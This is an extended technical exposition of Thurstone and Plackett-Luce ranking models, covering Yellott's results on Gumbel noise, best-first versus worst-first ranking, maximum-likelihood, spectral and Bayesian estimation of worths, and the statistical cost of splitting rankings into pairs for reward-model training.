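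P(A, B, C) = P(B beats C) − P(B wins)

Now suppose that the ranking also factors into separate choices, so that P(A, B, C) = P(A wins) × P(B beats C). Substituting this into the identity and rearranging gives

P(B beats C) = P(B wins) / [P(B wins) + P(C wins)]

This is Luce's choice axiom for three options. The two methods can therefore agree on every ranking of three options only if the winner choices satisfy the axiom. With normal noise, the winner choices violate it. A, B and C win with probabilities 0.517, 0.299 and 0.184, so the odds of A over C are about 2.8 to 1 when all three options are available, but they are about 2.5 to 1 when only A and C are.

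Gamma noise lies between the exponential race and the normal model. Marden mentions that Henery and Stern used it in the 1980s. In its simplest form, each option scores points at random moments, at a rate equal to its worth, and finishes when it reaches a target number of points. If the target is one, this is the exponential race. If it is two, A beats B with probability (5/8)² × (1 + 2 × 3/8), or about 0.684, up from 5/8, because a longer race favours the stronger option. The restart argument also fails, since an option still racing when the winner finishes may already have one point. As the target grows, the distribution of finishing times gets closer to normal.

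None of these differences is large. Marden conjectures that all reasonable kinds of noise give approximately the same choice probabilities, so one may as well use the model that is easiest to compute, which he guesses is Luce's. The table supports this conjecture for three options of similar strength, where no one-draw probability differs from Plackett-Luce by more than 0.02. It gives weaker support for long lists or options of very different strengths, where small differences in the tails of the noise may matter more.

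### Which noise satisfies the choice axiom?

In 1977, Yellott asked whether any noise other than the Gumbel would also produce choices that satisfy the axiom. For pairs, the answer depends only on the distribution of the difference between the two noise terms. Adams and Messick had shown in 1957 that pairwise choices satisfy the axiom exactly when this difference has a logistic distribution, whose distribution function is the S-shaped curve in the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two Gumbel variables is logistic, but Yellott points out that the same is true of some other distributions. One example, from Laha's 1964 work, has a formula that fills at least a page. Yellott remarks that "no one would ever be tempted" to base a theory of choice on it, but it shows that data on pairs cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel.

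A theorem that Cramér proved in 1936 implies that if the difference between two independent variables is normal, both variables are normal too. So among independent, identically distributed noise, only normal noise can reproduce all the pairwise predictions of Case V. Thurstone seems to have assumed this nine years before the proof.

Yellott's theorem assumes that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed across options. It also assumes that the difference between two noise terms has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function, which rules out pairwise probabilities of zero or one. Under these assumptions, choices from three options and from every pair of them satisfy Luce's axiom for all values of the m_i if and only if the noise is Gumbel, with any location and scale.

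The proof turns on what choices can reveal. A choice among three options depends only on the differences X₂ − X₁ and X₃ − X₁, so choices under every possible set of m_i reveal the joint distribution of those two differences. To work back to the noise itself, Yellott uses its characteristic function f(t), the average value of exp(itX), which determines the distribution completely. In these terms, the choices reveal the product

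f(s) × f(t) × f(−s − t)

for all s and t. If f is never zero, we can divide by its values, and the product then determines f up to a shift of the noise. The Gumbel distribution's characteristic function is never zero, so only another Gumbel can match it.

Independence is essential here because adding the same random amount to every utility changes the noise but not the choices. In *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, de Palma and Kilani (2023) also describe correlated Gumbel utilities that still satisfy the axiom, an example they trace to Strauss (1979). So data that satisfy the axiom don't prove that the noise is independent and Gumbel.

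In 1977, Yellott also conjectured that choices from three options could distinguish any two noise distributions of different shapes, not just the Gumbel from the others. A year later, Yellott (1978), in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, showed that this was wrong. The counterexample consists of the densities

[sin(πx) / (πx)]² × [1 + cos(10πx)] and [sin(πx) / (πx)]² × [1 + sin(10πx)]

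Only the first distribution is symmetric, but both give the same probabilities for every choice from three options. Their characteristic functions are zero over whole intervals, so the division in the earlier proof is impossible. This doesn't affect the theorem about the Gumbel.

Yellott (1980) proves that if two Thurstone models give the same choice probabilities for every set of up to n options, they also give the same ranking probabilities for those options. Rankings therefore can't distinguish Thurstone models that choices can't, even though n options have n! possible rankings and only n possible winners. This holds even with correlated noise, provided the noise distribution stays fixed while the m_i vary.

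### Cups of coffee

Yellott also derived Gumbel noise from an assumption that looks much weaker than the choice axiom. Suppose someone is choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the same person is offered ten identical servings of each but can still have only one drink, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott calls this invariance under uniform expansion of the choice set.

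The choice axiom implies this invariance, because multiplying the total worth of each drink by ten leaves the proportions unchanged. Invariance doesn't imply the choice axiom in general, but Yellott proves that it does for Thurstone models with independent, identically distributed noise. If the predictions of such a model are invariant for every number of drinks and every number of copies, the noise must be Gumbel, and the choice axiom follows.

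With k copies of each drink, what matters is the best impression among the copies. If one noise term has distribution function F(x), the highest of k independent terms has distribution function F(x)^k. For the Gumbel,

F(x)^k = exp(−k exp(−x)) = exp(−exp(−(x − log k))) = F(x − log k)

so the best of k draws has the same distribution as a single draw plus log k. Every drink gains the same amount, and the chances do not change. Yellott's proof runs the argument backwards. Invariance requires the highest of k draws to be a shifted copy of a single draw, and only the Gumbel has this property for every k.

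With normal noise, choice probabilities change when every option is duplicated. If one cup of coffee beats one cup of tea with probability 0.625 under Case V, offering two cups of each raises the probability of choosing coffee to about 0.65. As the number of cups grows, the highest noisy utility among the cups of each drink varies less, so the preferred drink eventually wins almost every time.

This derivation is less convincing than it seems in the coffee example, because it assumes that identical cups produce independent impressions. Someone who wants coffee this morning will probably want all ten cups. If the copies share one impression, extra copies make no difference under any noise distribution, so invariance is no longer a reason to choose the Gumbel.

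### Ranking from the bottom up

Instead of picking the best option first, a judge could remove the worst, then the worst of the rest, and so on. The natural way to model this is to invert the worths, so that an option's chance of removal is proportional to 1/w. In the running example, A is then judged worse than B with probability (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/3) = 0.375, so A still beats B with probability 0.625. The other pairs also keep their probabilities. But the chance that A comes last in a ranking of all three is

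(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 0.194

while under the Plackett-Luce model it is 0.086 + 0.075, or 0.161. The full rankings compare as follows:

| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| A, C, B | 0.200 | 0.230 |
| B, A, C | 0.214 | 0.181 |
| B, C, A | 0.086 | 0.116 |
| C, A, B | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| C, B, A | 0.075 | 0.077 |

Best-first ranking gives each option the utility r_i + G_i, while worst-first ranking with inverse worths is equivalent to using r_i − G_i and removing the option with the lowest utility first. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables is symmetric, so pairwise probabilities are the same whether the noise is added or subtracted. With three options, the skew of the Gumbel distribution starts to affect the ranking probabilities. Adding the noise occasionally gives an option a very high utility, whereas subtracting it occasionally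 gives one a very low utility, so a strong option like A ends up last more often under worst-first ranking.

Symmetric noise has the same distribution whether we add or subtract it, so with one draw of noise, a Thurstone model gives each ranking the same probability whether the options are ranked from best to worst or from worst to best. Yellott calls such a model reversible. His 1980 paper proves that, with independent and identically distributed noise, a model is reversible for every number of options only if the noise is symmetric, though some unusual asymmetric distributions give models that are reversible up to a certain number. The one-draw normal probabilities in the earlier table lie almost exactly halfway between the two columns here.

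Yellott found by computer search that, for three options, the probability of any ranking differs by at most 0.05 between the two directions. He considered this difference practically impossible to detect in an experiment, but that seems too pessimistic for large datasets. In the running example, if we knew the worths, about a thousand independent rankings would usually be enough to distinguish a 16.1% chance that A comes last from a 19.4% chance.

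The mismatch cannot be removed by choosing better worths. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, extended a result of Luce's to show that three plausible conditions together force every option to be equally likely to win. Yellott states them as follows:

- In each direction, choices and rankings come from the same random utilities, so an option's chance of being picked equals its chance of coming first in the ranking.
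- Both best-first and worst-first rankings are products of independent choices.
- A ranking has the same probability in both directions.

The proof is short. The first two conditions imply the choice axiom for best choices and for worst choices, so each direction has its own set of worths. Applied to pairs, the third condition makes the worst-first worths the inverses of the best-first ones. If the worths are a, b and c, the probability of the ranking A, B, C must then satisfy

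[a / (a + b + c)] × [b / (b + c)] = [(1/c) / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)] × [(1/b) / (1/a + 1/b)]

which simplifies to b² = ac. The same must hold for every other order, so a² = bc and c² = ab as well, and all three worths must be equal. The running example comes close to meeting the condition for A, B, C, since b² is 9 and ac is 10, and the two probabilities for that ranking are almost the same. For A, C, B the condition is c² = ab, or 4 = 15, and the gap is much larger.

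De Palma and Kilani reach the same conclusion without assuming that anyone ranks in stages. They start from a single probability distribution over rankings and assume that people name the top option as best and the bottom option as worst. If both kinds of choice satisfy Luce's axiom, all options must be equally likely to be picked. In the Plackett-Luce model, only the worst choices violate the axiom. The odds of A rather than B being named worst are 0.6 to 1 when only those two are on offer, but about 0.49 to 1 when all three are.

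To avoid this problem, Yellott suggested in 1977 that the judge reverse the scores but not the noise, choosing the worst option by picking the highest value of −r_i + G_i. Best and worst choices then both satisfy the axiom, with worths that are inverses of each other, but they no longer come from the same utilities. According to de Palma and Kilani, most software for surveys that ask for both the best and the worst option uses a similar compromise, multiplying the Plackett-Luce chance of the best option by an inverse-worth chance of the worst among the rest. This agrees with the Plackett-Luce model for three options, because the worst of the remaining two is the loser of a pair, but generally not for four or more.

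## How are the worths estimated from rankings?

The calculations so far assumed known worths, but an analyst usually has only the rankings and looks for the worths that make those rankings most probable. For most data, no formula gives these worths, but the shape of the Plackett-Luce likelihood lets simple algorithms find its maximum.

### The log-likelihood and its slope

The log-likelihood of several independent rankings is a sum over the stages of all of them. With S for the choice set at a stage, it is

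ℓ(r) = sum over all stages of [r_winner − log(sum of exp(r_k) over every option k in S)]

Take four rankings of three options: ABC, ACB, BAC and CAB. Each ranking has two stages, so there are eight in total. A wins four stages, and B and C win two each.

To find the slope of ℓ in one option's score, we differentiate each stage. The first term adds 1 if the option won. The second subtracts exp(r_i) divided by the sum, which is the option's chance of winning that stage. Therefore

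slope for option i = stages that i won − stages that the model expects i to win

If all three scores are equal, A is expected to win a third of the four three-way stages and half of its two head-to-head stages, or 2.33 stages in all. A won 4, so the slope for A's score is 1.67 and the score should rise. B and C are each expected to win 2.83 stages but won 2, so their scores should fall.

First and second place each count as one win, but the runner-up's expected number of wins includes one more stage, because it was still available after the winner was chosen. When the scores are equal, a single ranking of three options pushes the winner's score up by 0.67 and the runner-up's up by 0.17, and pushes the loser's down by 0.83.

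At the maximum every slope is zero. In the example, swapping B and C leaves the set of rankings unchanged, so B and C must have the same worth. Write a for A's worth and (1 − a)/2 for each of the others. The likelihood is then proportional to a⁴(1 − a)² / (1 + a)², and setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives

4/a = 2/(1 − a) + 2/(1 + a) = 4/(1 − a²), so a = 1 − a²

The solution is a = 0.618, with 0.191 each for B and C. As a check, A's expected number of stage wins with these worths is 4 × 0.618 + 2 × 0.764 = 4, which is the number it won.

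### Why there is only one peak

Suppose we change each option k's score at a constant rate v_k. Each stage then contributes minus the variance of v_k to the second derivative of ℓ, where k is drawn with that stage's choice probabilities. A variance is never negative, so ℓ is concave in the scores, and a method that keeps increasing ℓ cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. ℓ is not concave in the worths, although it still has only one stationary point there.

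The variance is zero when v_k is the same for every option in the choice set. The likelihood therefore always has a flat direction, in which every worth is multiplied by the same factor, so the scale of the worths has to be fixed by convention. If one panel ranks only wines and another only beers, there is a second flat direction, because multiplying the worths of all the wines by the same factor doesn't change the likelihood.

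The curvature also gives an approximate standard error. In the example, A's score exceeds the other two by 1.17, with a standard error of about 0.88. The fitted worths make the four rankings only 2.6 times as probable as equal worths do, so the evidence that A is better is weak.

### When a finite maximum exists

A concave function can also keep rising without reaching a peak. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives the condition that rules this out, which dates back to Ford in 1957. However we divide the options into two groups, some option in each group must finish above some option in the other. If this holds, exactly one set of worths fits best, up to scale. If instead one group wins every comparison with the other, no finite worths fit best, because moving the groups further apart always improves the fit. If the two groups are never compared, like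 the wines and the beers, we cannot tell from the data how one group's worths relate to the other's, so any worths that fit best are not unique.

The condition can hold even if one option never finishes above another. If we drop CAB from the example, C never finishes above A, but the condition still holds through a chain in which C finishes above B in ACB and B finishes above A in BAC.

If we keep only the rankings ABC and ACB, A always wins. The likelihood is then a²/4, which keeps growing as a approaches 1. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to A's score is 2 − 2a, which is positive at every finite score, so raising the score always improves the fit. A's estimated score is therefore infinite, and it would still be infinite with two hundred such rankings.

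Data often fail the condition in practice. A single ranking always fails it, because its winner has never lost. In data that record only winners, any option that never wins gets a worth of zero. Hunter's example, the 36 NASCAR races of 2002, included four drivers who came last in every race they entered. Hunter removed them and fitted the model to the other 83.

### Pseudo-rankings and penalties

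As another repair, Hunter suggested giving each competitor a tiny fraction of a win against every other. The R package PlackettLuce, by Turner, Kosmidis and Firth, does something similar by default. It adds an imaginary "ghost" option with a fixed worth and gives every real option half a win and half a loss against it. Every option then has a chain of wins and losses to every other, so the condition holds.

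For ABC and ACB, with the ghost's worth set to 1, the best-fitting worths are exactly 5 for A and 0.5 each for B and C, so A's chance of winning the three-way choice is 5/6. We can check this by comparing A's actual and expected wins. A has 2.5 wins with the ghost comparisons included, and its expected number under the model is also 2.5, with 2 × 5/6 from the real rankings and 5/6 from the ghost.

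The finite estimate depends on the ghost's weight. If each option gets a full win and a full loss against the ghost, A's chance falls from 83% to about 74%. Two rankings are too few to show which figure is better, so choosing the weight means assuming in advance how far apart the options tend to be. The weight matters less with more data.

A penalty on large scores has the same effect. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) fits the Plackett-Luce model to an AI model's ranked product recommendations and uses a ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the parameters. The stated reason is that concavity alone does not guarantee a finite maximum.

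### Hunter's MM algorithm

The awkward part of the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the total worth at each stage, since it ties the options' worths together. Hunter replaces it with something simpler. The graph of a logarithm lies below its tangent lines, so if T is the total worth at a stage and T₀ is its value under the current estimate,

−log T ≥ −log T₀ − T/T₀ + 1

with equality when T = T₀. Substituting the right-hand side at every stage gives a function that lies below ℓ and touches it at the current worths. In this new function each worth appears separately, and we can maximise it by hand:

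new w_i = (stages that i won) / (sum of 1/T₀ over the stages where i was on offer)

Because the lower function touches ℓ at the current worths, any step that raises the lower function also raises ℓ. The algorithm builds a new lower function at the new worths and repeats. MM stands for minorization-maximization, and minorizing means finding such a lower function. In simpler terms, the update multiplies each item's worth by the number of stages the item won divided by the number it was expected to win.

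For the four rankings, start with worths of 1/3 each. The total is 1 at a three-way stage and 2/3 at a head-to-head stage, so 1/T₀ is 1 or 1.5. A was on offer at four three-way stages and two head-to-head ones, while B and C were each on offer at four and three:

- A: 4 / (4 × 1 + 2 × 1.5) = 4/7 ≈ 0.571
- B and C: 2 / (4 × 1 + 3 × 1.5) = 2/8.5 ≈ 0.235

Dividing by their sum gives 0.548, 0.226 and 0.226. Further updates move A's worth to 0.596, 0.611 and 0.616, on the way to 0.618.

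Hunter proved that the MM algorithm converges to the maximum from any starting point whenever the condition on groups holds. The main alternative, Newton-Raphson, uses the curvature to take larger steps, but it must invert a large matrix at each step and can overshoot. On the NASCAR data, MM took 26 iterations and about 0.2 million arithmetic operations. Newton-Raphson took about 14 million operations, and four of its ten steps would have lowered the likelihood, so Hunter replaced them with MM steps.

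### The spectral method

Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, found a different way to reach the same maximum. They treat the worths as the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states at rates that depend only on its current state. Here the states are the options, and the jumps go from losers to winners.

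To see why this works, start from the fact that at the maximum, option i's wins equal its expected wins. For each stage that i won, write the 1 on the left as the sum of w_k/T over every option on offer, where T is the stage's total worth. The terms for i itself then cancel from both sides, leaving

sum of w_j/T over the options j that i beat, at every stage i won = sum of w_i/T over every stage i lost

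The two sides of the equation can be pictured as flows in a crowd of people spread over the options in proportion to the worths. At each stage, people at every losing option move to the winner at rate 1/T. The left-hand side is the flow of people into i, and the right-hand side is the flow out. When the two are equal for every option, the crowd's distribution stops changing, and standard linear algebra can find that distribution.

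The rates depend on T, which depends on the unknown worths. Maystre and Grossglauser first treat all worths as equal, which makes each rate proportional to 1 divided by the size of the choice set. In the example, people then leave A at a total rate of 2/3 and move to A from each of the others at a rate of 7/6. The flows balance when a × 2/3 = (1 − a) × 7/6, which gives a = 7/11, or 0.636. We can stop there or recalculate the rates with the new worths and repeat. The table compares the two algorithms' estimates of A's worth.

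| Pass | MM | Spectral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.548 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.596 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.611 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.618 |

A spectral pass costs more than an MM pass. Both go through every option at every stage once, but the spectral method must also find the resting distribution. In return it usually needs far fewer passes, as Maystre and Grossglauser found when they ran both to nearly the exact maximum:

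| Data | Options | Observations | MM | Repeated spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASCAR | 83 | 36 rankings | 4 passes, 0.10 s | 3 passes, 0.08 s |
| Sushi | 100 | 5,000 rankings | 4 passes, 1.09 s | 2 passes, 0.42 s |
| GIFGIF (animated images) | 5,503 | 95,281 pairs | 119 passes, 110 s | 10 passes, 22 s |
| YouTube | 16,187 | 1,128,704 pairs | 8,680 passes, 22,444 s | 12 passes, 414 s |

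MM needed only 4 passes on the NASCAR data, compared with Hunter's 26, because the stopping rule was looser. The large savings over MM are all on paired comparisons. MM updates an option's worth using only the worths of options that appeared alongside it, so it converges slowly when most pairs of options have never been compared. Long rankings connect many options at once, and on those MM is nearly as fast.

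Stopping after a single spectral pass is less accurate than maximum likelihood. The scores from the two methods typically differed by 0.03 on the sushi data and by 1.29 on the GIFGIF data. A difference of 1.29 is enough to change the odds between two options by a factor of more than three. In simulations with 1,024 options, the maximum-likelihood scores were always closer to the true ones.

A second pass removes most of this disadvantage. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou, Wang and Yu) proves that, with plenty of data, a second pass that uses the worths from the first is as precise as maximum likelihood. The weights matter little when the options have similar worths. If all worths are equal and people rank options in threes, giving every stage the same weight regardless of its size raises the variance of a score by only about 4%.

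### Bayesian estimation

Maximum likelihood gives one set of worths. A Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution over the worths, called the posterior, which also describes how uncertain they still are. The posterior combines the likelihood with a prior, which is the distribution assumed for the worths before seeing the data.

Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, base their method on the exponential race, in which each option's worth is its rate of arrival. The average wait for the first arrival in a choice set of total worth T is 1/T. The denominator in Hunter's update is therefore the expected time an option spent waiting, so the update divides the option's wins by its expected waiting time, which is the usual way to estimate a rate.

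Each worth is given a gamma prior, a standard distribution for positive numbers, with shape a and rate b. If we knew the waiting times, the posterior for each worth would also be a gamma distribution, with shape a + wins and rate b + waiting time. Since we don't know them, Caron and Doucet's Gibbs sampler simulates them, alternating between drawing a waiting time for every stage given the current worths and drawing new worths given those times. After many rounds, the draws represent the posterior. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) uses these updates to compare recommendation algorithms, and *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) extends the idea to a model that sorts both the rankers and the options into groups.

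An analyst who wants only the peak of the posterior can change Hunter's update slightly, adding a − 1 to the wins and b to the waiting time. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) does this with an adjustable weight λ and a prior guess π_i for each worth:

new w_i = (wins + λ) / (waiting time + λ/π_i)

With no data this returns the prior guess, and as the data accumulate the guess matters less.

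The choice of prior can reverse an ordering. In the 2002 NASCAR season, P. J. Jones entered one race and came fourth in a field of 43, while Mark Martin entered all 36 and finished twelfth on average. By maximum likelihood, Jones's score is 2.07 higher than Martin's. With the default ghost in PlackettLuce, the lead shrinks to 1.29. In Caron and Doucet's analysis, Jones's average score under the posterior is 0.68 lower than Martin's. They estimated the strength of the prior from the data, and since most drivers turned out to be fairly similar, one good race counted for little. Ranking Martin higher seems more sensible, because Jones has only one result.

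Older results can also count less in the estimate. *A Comparison of Truncated and Time-Weighted Plackett–Luce Models for Probabilistic Forecasting* (Henderson and Kirrane, 2018) fitted Bayesian versions of the model to Formula One races and found that giving older races less weight could improve forecasts.

### Ties

The Plackett-Luce model gives ties no probability, but judges often cannot separate two options. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend a method that Davidson proposed for pairs in 1970. At each stage, the possible outcomes include every shared win as well as every outright one. With three options, their probabilities are proportional to

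- w_A, w_B and w_C for outright wins
- δ₂√(w_A w_B), and likewise for the other pairs, for two-way ties
- δ₃ ∛(w_A w_B w_C) for a three-way tie

where δ₂ and δ₃ measure how common ties are. Suppose the worths are 5, 3 and 2, δ₂ is 0.5 and there are no three-way ties. A then wins outright with probability 0.34, and A and B share first place with probability 0.13. Among outright wins, the options still have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, so Luce's choice axiom holds for those.

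Allowing ties changes estimation little, because a shared win counts as a fraction of a win. In a tournament where every group of three meets equally often, the estimated worths put the players in the same order as a league table that awards 6 points for an outright win, 3 for a two-way tie and 2 for a three-way tie.

For a ranking, the model applies this rule at every stage and removes all the tied winners together. But the number of possible outcomes grows quickly. If ten options can tie in any combination, the first stage alone has 1,023. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) therefore proposes a different model, based on whole-number waiting times, so that several options can arrive at the same moment.

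*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* avoids tie parameters because they make one option's chance of beating another depend on whether a third ties with either of them. Instead, it averages the log-likelihood over all possible orders of the tied options. This treats tied options as having an order that was not observed, which is suitable when measurements are too coarse to separate two algorithms. It is less suitable when a judge finds two options equally good, because the frequency of ties is then evidence of how close the options are.

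### Scores computed from features

So far each option has had its own free score. We can instead compute the score from the option's features, such as the price and sweetness of a wine. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum, r_i = β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + …, and the task is to estimate the weights β. By the chain rule of calculus,

slope for a weight = sum over options of (stages won − stages expected) × (change in the option's score per unit of that weight)

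For a weighted sum, the last factor is the feature's value. If winning wines tend to be sweeter than the model predicts, the weight on sweetness rises. In the four-ranking example, if A has a feature that B and C lack, the best weight for that feature is 1.17, the same as the earlier gap in scores.

The log-likelihood is still concave in the weights, because the scores are linear in them. *Spectral Survival Analysis* (2025) adapts the spectral method to a closely related problem in medicine, where the ranking is the order in which patients experience an event and the scores come from the patients' characteristics.

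A neural network can replace the weighted sum. Training still uses the difference between stages won and stages expected, and backpropagation, the usual method for training networks, passes this difference back to every weight. But the log-likelihood is no longer concave in the weights, so training may reach different solutions from different starting points.

A model that computes scores from features can score options that nobody has ranked. It can also learn when each option appears in only one ranking, as responses to a prompt usually do in reward-model training. If each option had its own free score, such data would always fail the condition for a finite maximum. Shared weights connect the rankings, but the estimates can still be infinite. If some setting of the weights gives the actual winner the highest score at every stage, multiplying all the scores by a larger number always improves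 the fit. A large network can often reach such a setting on its training data, so developers need to add a penalty or stop training early to keep the scores finite.

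## Should a ranking be kept whole or split into pairs?

One can fit the Plackett-Luce likelihood to whole rankings, or split each ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model. OpenAI split its rankings when it trained InstructGPT. If the Plackett-Luce model holds, both methods converge to the same worths as the data grows, and using whole rankings takes slightly less data to reach the same accuracy. If the model doesn't hold, the methods generally converge to different worths, and those fitted to pairs can predict pairwise choices better.

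### Two losses for one ranking

Rank-breaking replaces a ranking with some or all of the paired comparisons it implies and treats them as independent. The ranking B, A, C implies B over A, B over C and A over C. A full ranking of K options implies K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and a top-m ranking implies m(2K − m − 1)/2, the count given in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019). With four options, the answer "B, then D" implies five pairs, because it leaves only A and C unordered.

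Machine-learning researchers usually minimise a loss, which here is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. For a ranking x₁, x₂, …, x_K, the two losses are

Plackett-Luce loss = sum over i = 1 to K − 1 of [log(exp(r_x_i) + … + exp(r_x_K)) − r_x_i]

All-pairs loss = sum over all i < j of [log(exp(r_x_i) + exp(r_x_j)) − r_x_i]

The Plackett-Luce loss compares each option with everything ranked below it at once, while the all-pairs loss compares it with those same options one at a time. With the worths of the running example, the ranking B, A, C has a Plackett-Luce loss of −log(3/10 × 5/7), or 1.54, and an all-pairs loss of −log(3/8 × 3/5 × 5/7), or 1.83. These two values aren't comparable, because the product of the pair probabilities isn't the probability of the ranking. The useful comparison is between the scores that minimize each loss.

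The longest InstructGPT rankings, of nine responses, imply 36 pairs each. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Each response appeared in up to eight pairs, so the model could adjust to the same text up to eight times. The researchers then kept all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch, which stopped the overfitting. It also saved time, because the model scored each response only once rather than once for every pair it appeared in. But the loss was still an average over pairs, as if they were independent.

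### Why dependent pairs still give the right worths

The pairs within a ranking are not independent, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms depend on each other. The expected all-pairs loss therefore depends only on how often each option finishes ahead of each other option. Under the Plackett-Luce model, these frequencies match the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the true worths minimise each pair's expected loss and therefore the total. With enough rankings, the estimates approach the true worths, a property called consistency.

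Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, explain the same result in terms of ranks. When the all-pairs loss is at its minimum, each option's average rank in the data equals the average rank that the fitted worths predict. In the running example, B finishes ahead of A with probability 3/8 and C does so with probability 2/7, so A's expected rank is 1 + 3/8 + 2/7, or about 1.66. Han and Xu also prove consistency for rankings of different lengths and a growing number of options, if the rankings connect the options well enough.

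For the four rankings ABC, ACB, BAC and CAB, the two losses give similar worths. A finishes ahead of B in three of the four and ahead of C in three of the four, while B and C each finish ahead of the other twice. The all-pairs loss therefore gives A, B and C worths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while the Plackett-Luce loss gave 0.618, 0.191 and 0.191.

Because the pairs in a ranking are dependent, an analyst who counts the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine as independent comparisons will report standard errors that are too small. If people repeatedly rank the same K options and all worths are equal, the true standard error is √((K + 1)/3) times the reported one, or 1.83 times for nine options. The analyst can avoid this mistake by estimating the standard error from the variation between whole rankings instead of between pairs.

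### Which pairs can be left out?

Using only the neighbouring pairs in a ranking gives biased estimates, even though those pairs imply all the others. For example, B over A and A over C together imply B over C.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model only to neighbouring pairs gives the wrong worths, even with unlimited rankings. In the running example, the estimates approach 4.57, 3.15 and 2.28 instead of 5, 3 and 2. A comes directly above B in the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B, which have a total probability of 0.425, and B comes directly above A with probability 0.289. A therefore beats B in 59.5% of their neighbouring pairs, but in 62.5% of all rankings. The difference arises because neighbouring pairs leave out the rankings in which C comes between A and B, and A is ahead of B in 70% of those.

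Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that using only neighbouring pairs is consistent if and only if all the worths are equal. They also prove that three other selections are consistent: all pairs, all pairs that include one of the top k places, and all pairs within the bottom k places. Their estimator solves linear equations for the worths instead of maximising a likelihood. On simulated Plackett-Luce rankings, it was about as accurate as Hunter's MM algorithm when it used all pairs, and less accurate when it used only neighbouring pairs.

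In *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) find that a selection of pairs is consistent under the Plackett-Luce model exactly when it consists of complete stages. For example, if the selection compares third place with any lower place, it must compare third place with every lower place.

The choice axiom explains why, since it keeps the odds of A against B at 5 to 3 at every stage where both are available. If we pair the winner with every loser, we record a comparison of A and B whenever either wins such a stage, so the odds stay at 5 to 3. If we pair the winner only with the runner-up, we record the comparison only if the other comes second. Because the worths differ, B comes second with probability 3/5 after A wins, while A comes second with probability 5/7 after B wins, so the comparison is left out more often when A wins.

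The rule is different for other kinds of noise. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia prove that with normal noise, only the full set of pairs is consistent. With subtracted Gumbel noise, which corresponds to ranking from the bottom up, a consistent selection must pair each place it uses with every place above it. Only the full set of pairs works in all three cases, provided the analyst uses the right formula for the pair probabilities.

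Even using every known pair can give biased results when people give only part of a ranking. Suppose people name only the worst of the three options. If they name C, we learn that A and B both beat it. Among the comparisons of A and C collected this way, A wins 76% of the time, although it finishes ahead of C in only 71% of full rankings.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, show which pairs are safe to use in such data, assuming that the form of the question does not depend on the person's preferences. We can pair an option with every option below it if we know exactly which options are above it and which are below. In their example, a is ahead of everything, b is ahead of c, and b, c and d are all ahead of e, which is ahead of f. This order implies 13 pairs, but only six are safe: the five that a wins, and e over f.

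Rank-breaking discards a lot of information, but it can be useful for partial orders because their exact likelihood can be very slow to compute. That likelihood sums the probabilities of all the full rankings that fit the answer. If someone tells us which option is tenth and which nine are above it, the nine alone can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways. Rank-breaking avoids this sum, but Khetan and Oh's bounds suggest that the squared error could be up to about ten times as large in this case, ignoring logarithmic factors. Full and top-m rankings need no such sum, so splitting them doesn't have this advantage.

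### How much accuracy does splitting cost?

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao compare the two losses for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that both estimators converge to the true weights, and that the Plackett-Luce estimator has the smaller asymptotic variance (the variance when there are very many rankings). This is because maximum likelihood uses all the information in the data when the model is correct, while splitting the rankings into pairs loses some of it. For example, if everyone ranks the same options, the all-pairs estimate depends only on the average ranks.

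The loss is easy to calculate when people rank the same K options and all worths are equal. With n rankings, the variance of the difference between two estimated scores is approximately

Whole rankings: 2(K − 1) / [n(K − H_K)]

All pairs: 8(K + 1) / (3Kn)

where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The two are equal when K = 2, as they should be. The table shows how much splitting adds to the variance, both with equal weights and with a weighting that Khetan and Oh propose.

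| Options ranked | Extra variance, equal weights | Extra variance, Khetan and Oh's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 14.3% | 3.3% |

An analyst who splits rankings of nine items into pairs therefore needs about 14% more rankings to reach the same precision. With equal weights, the increase never exceeds a third, however long the rankings. Han and Xu likewise found in simulations that the standard deviation of the all-pairs estimate was only slightly larger.

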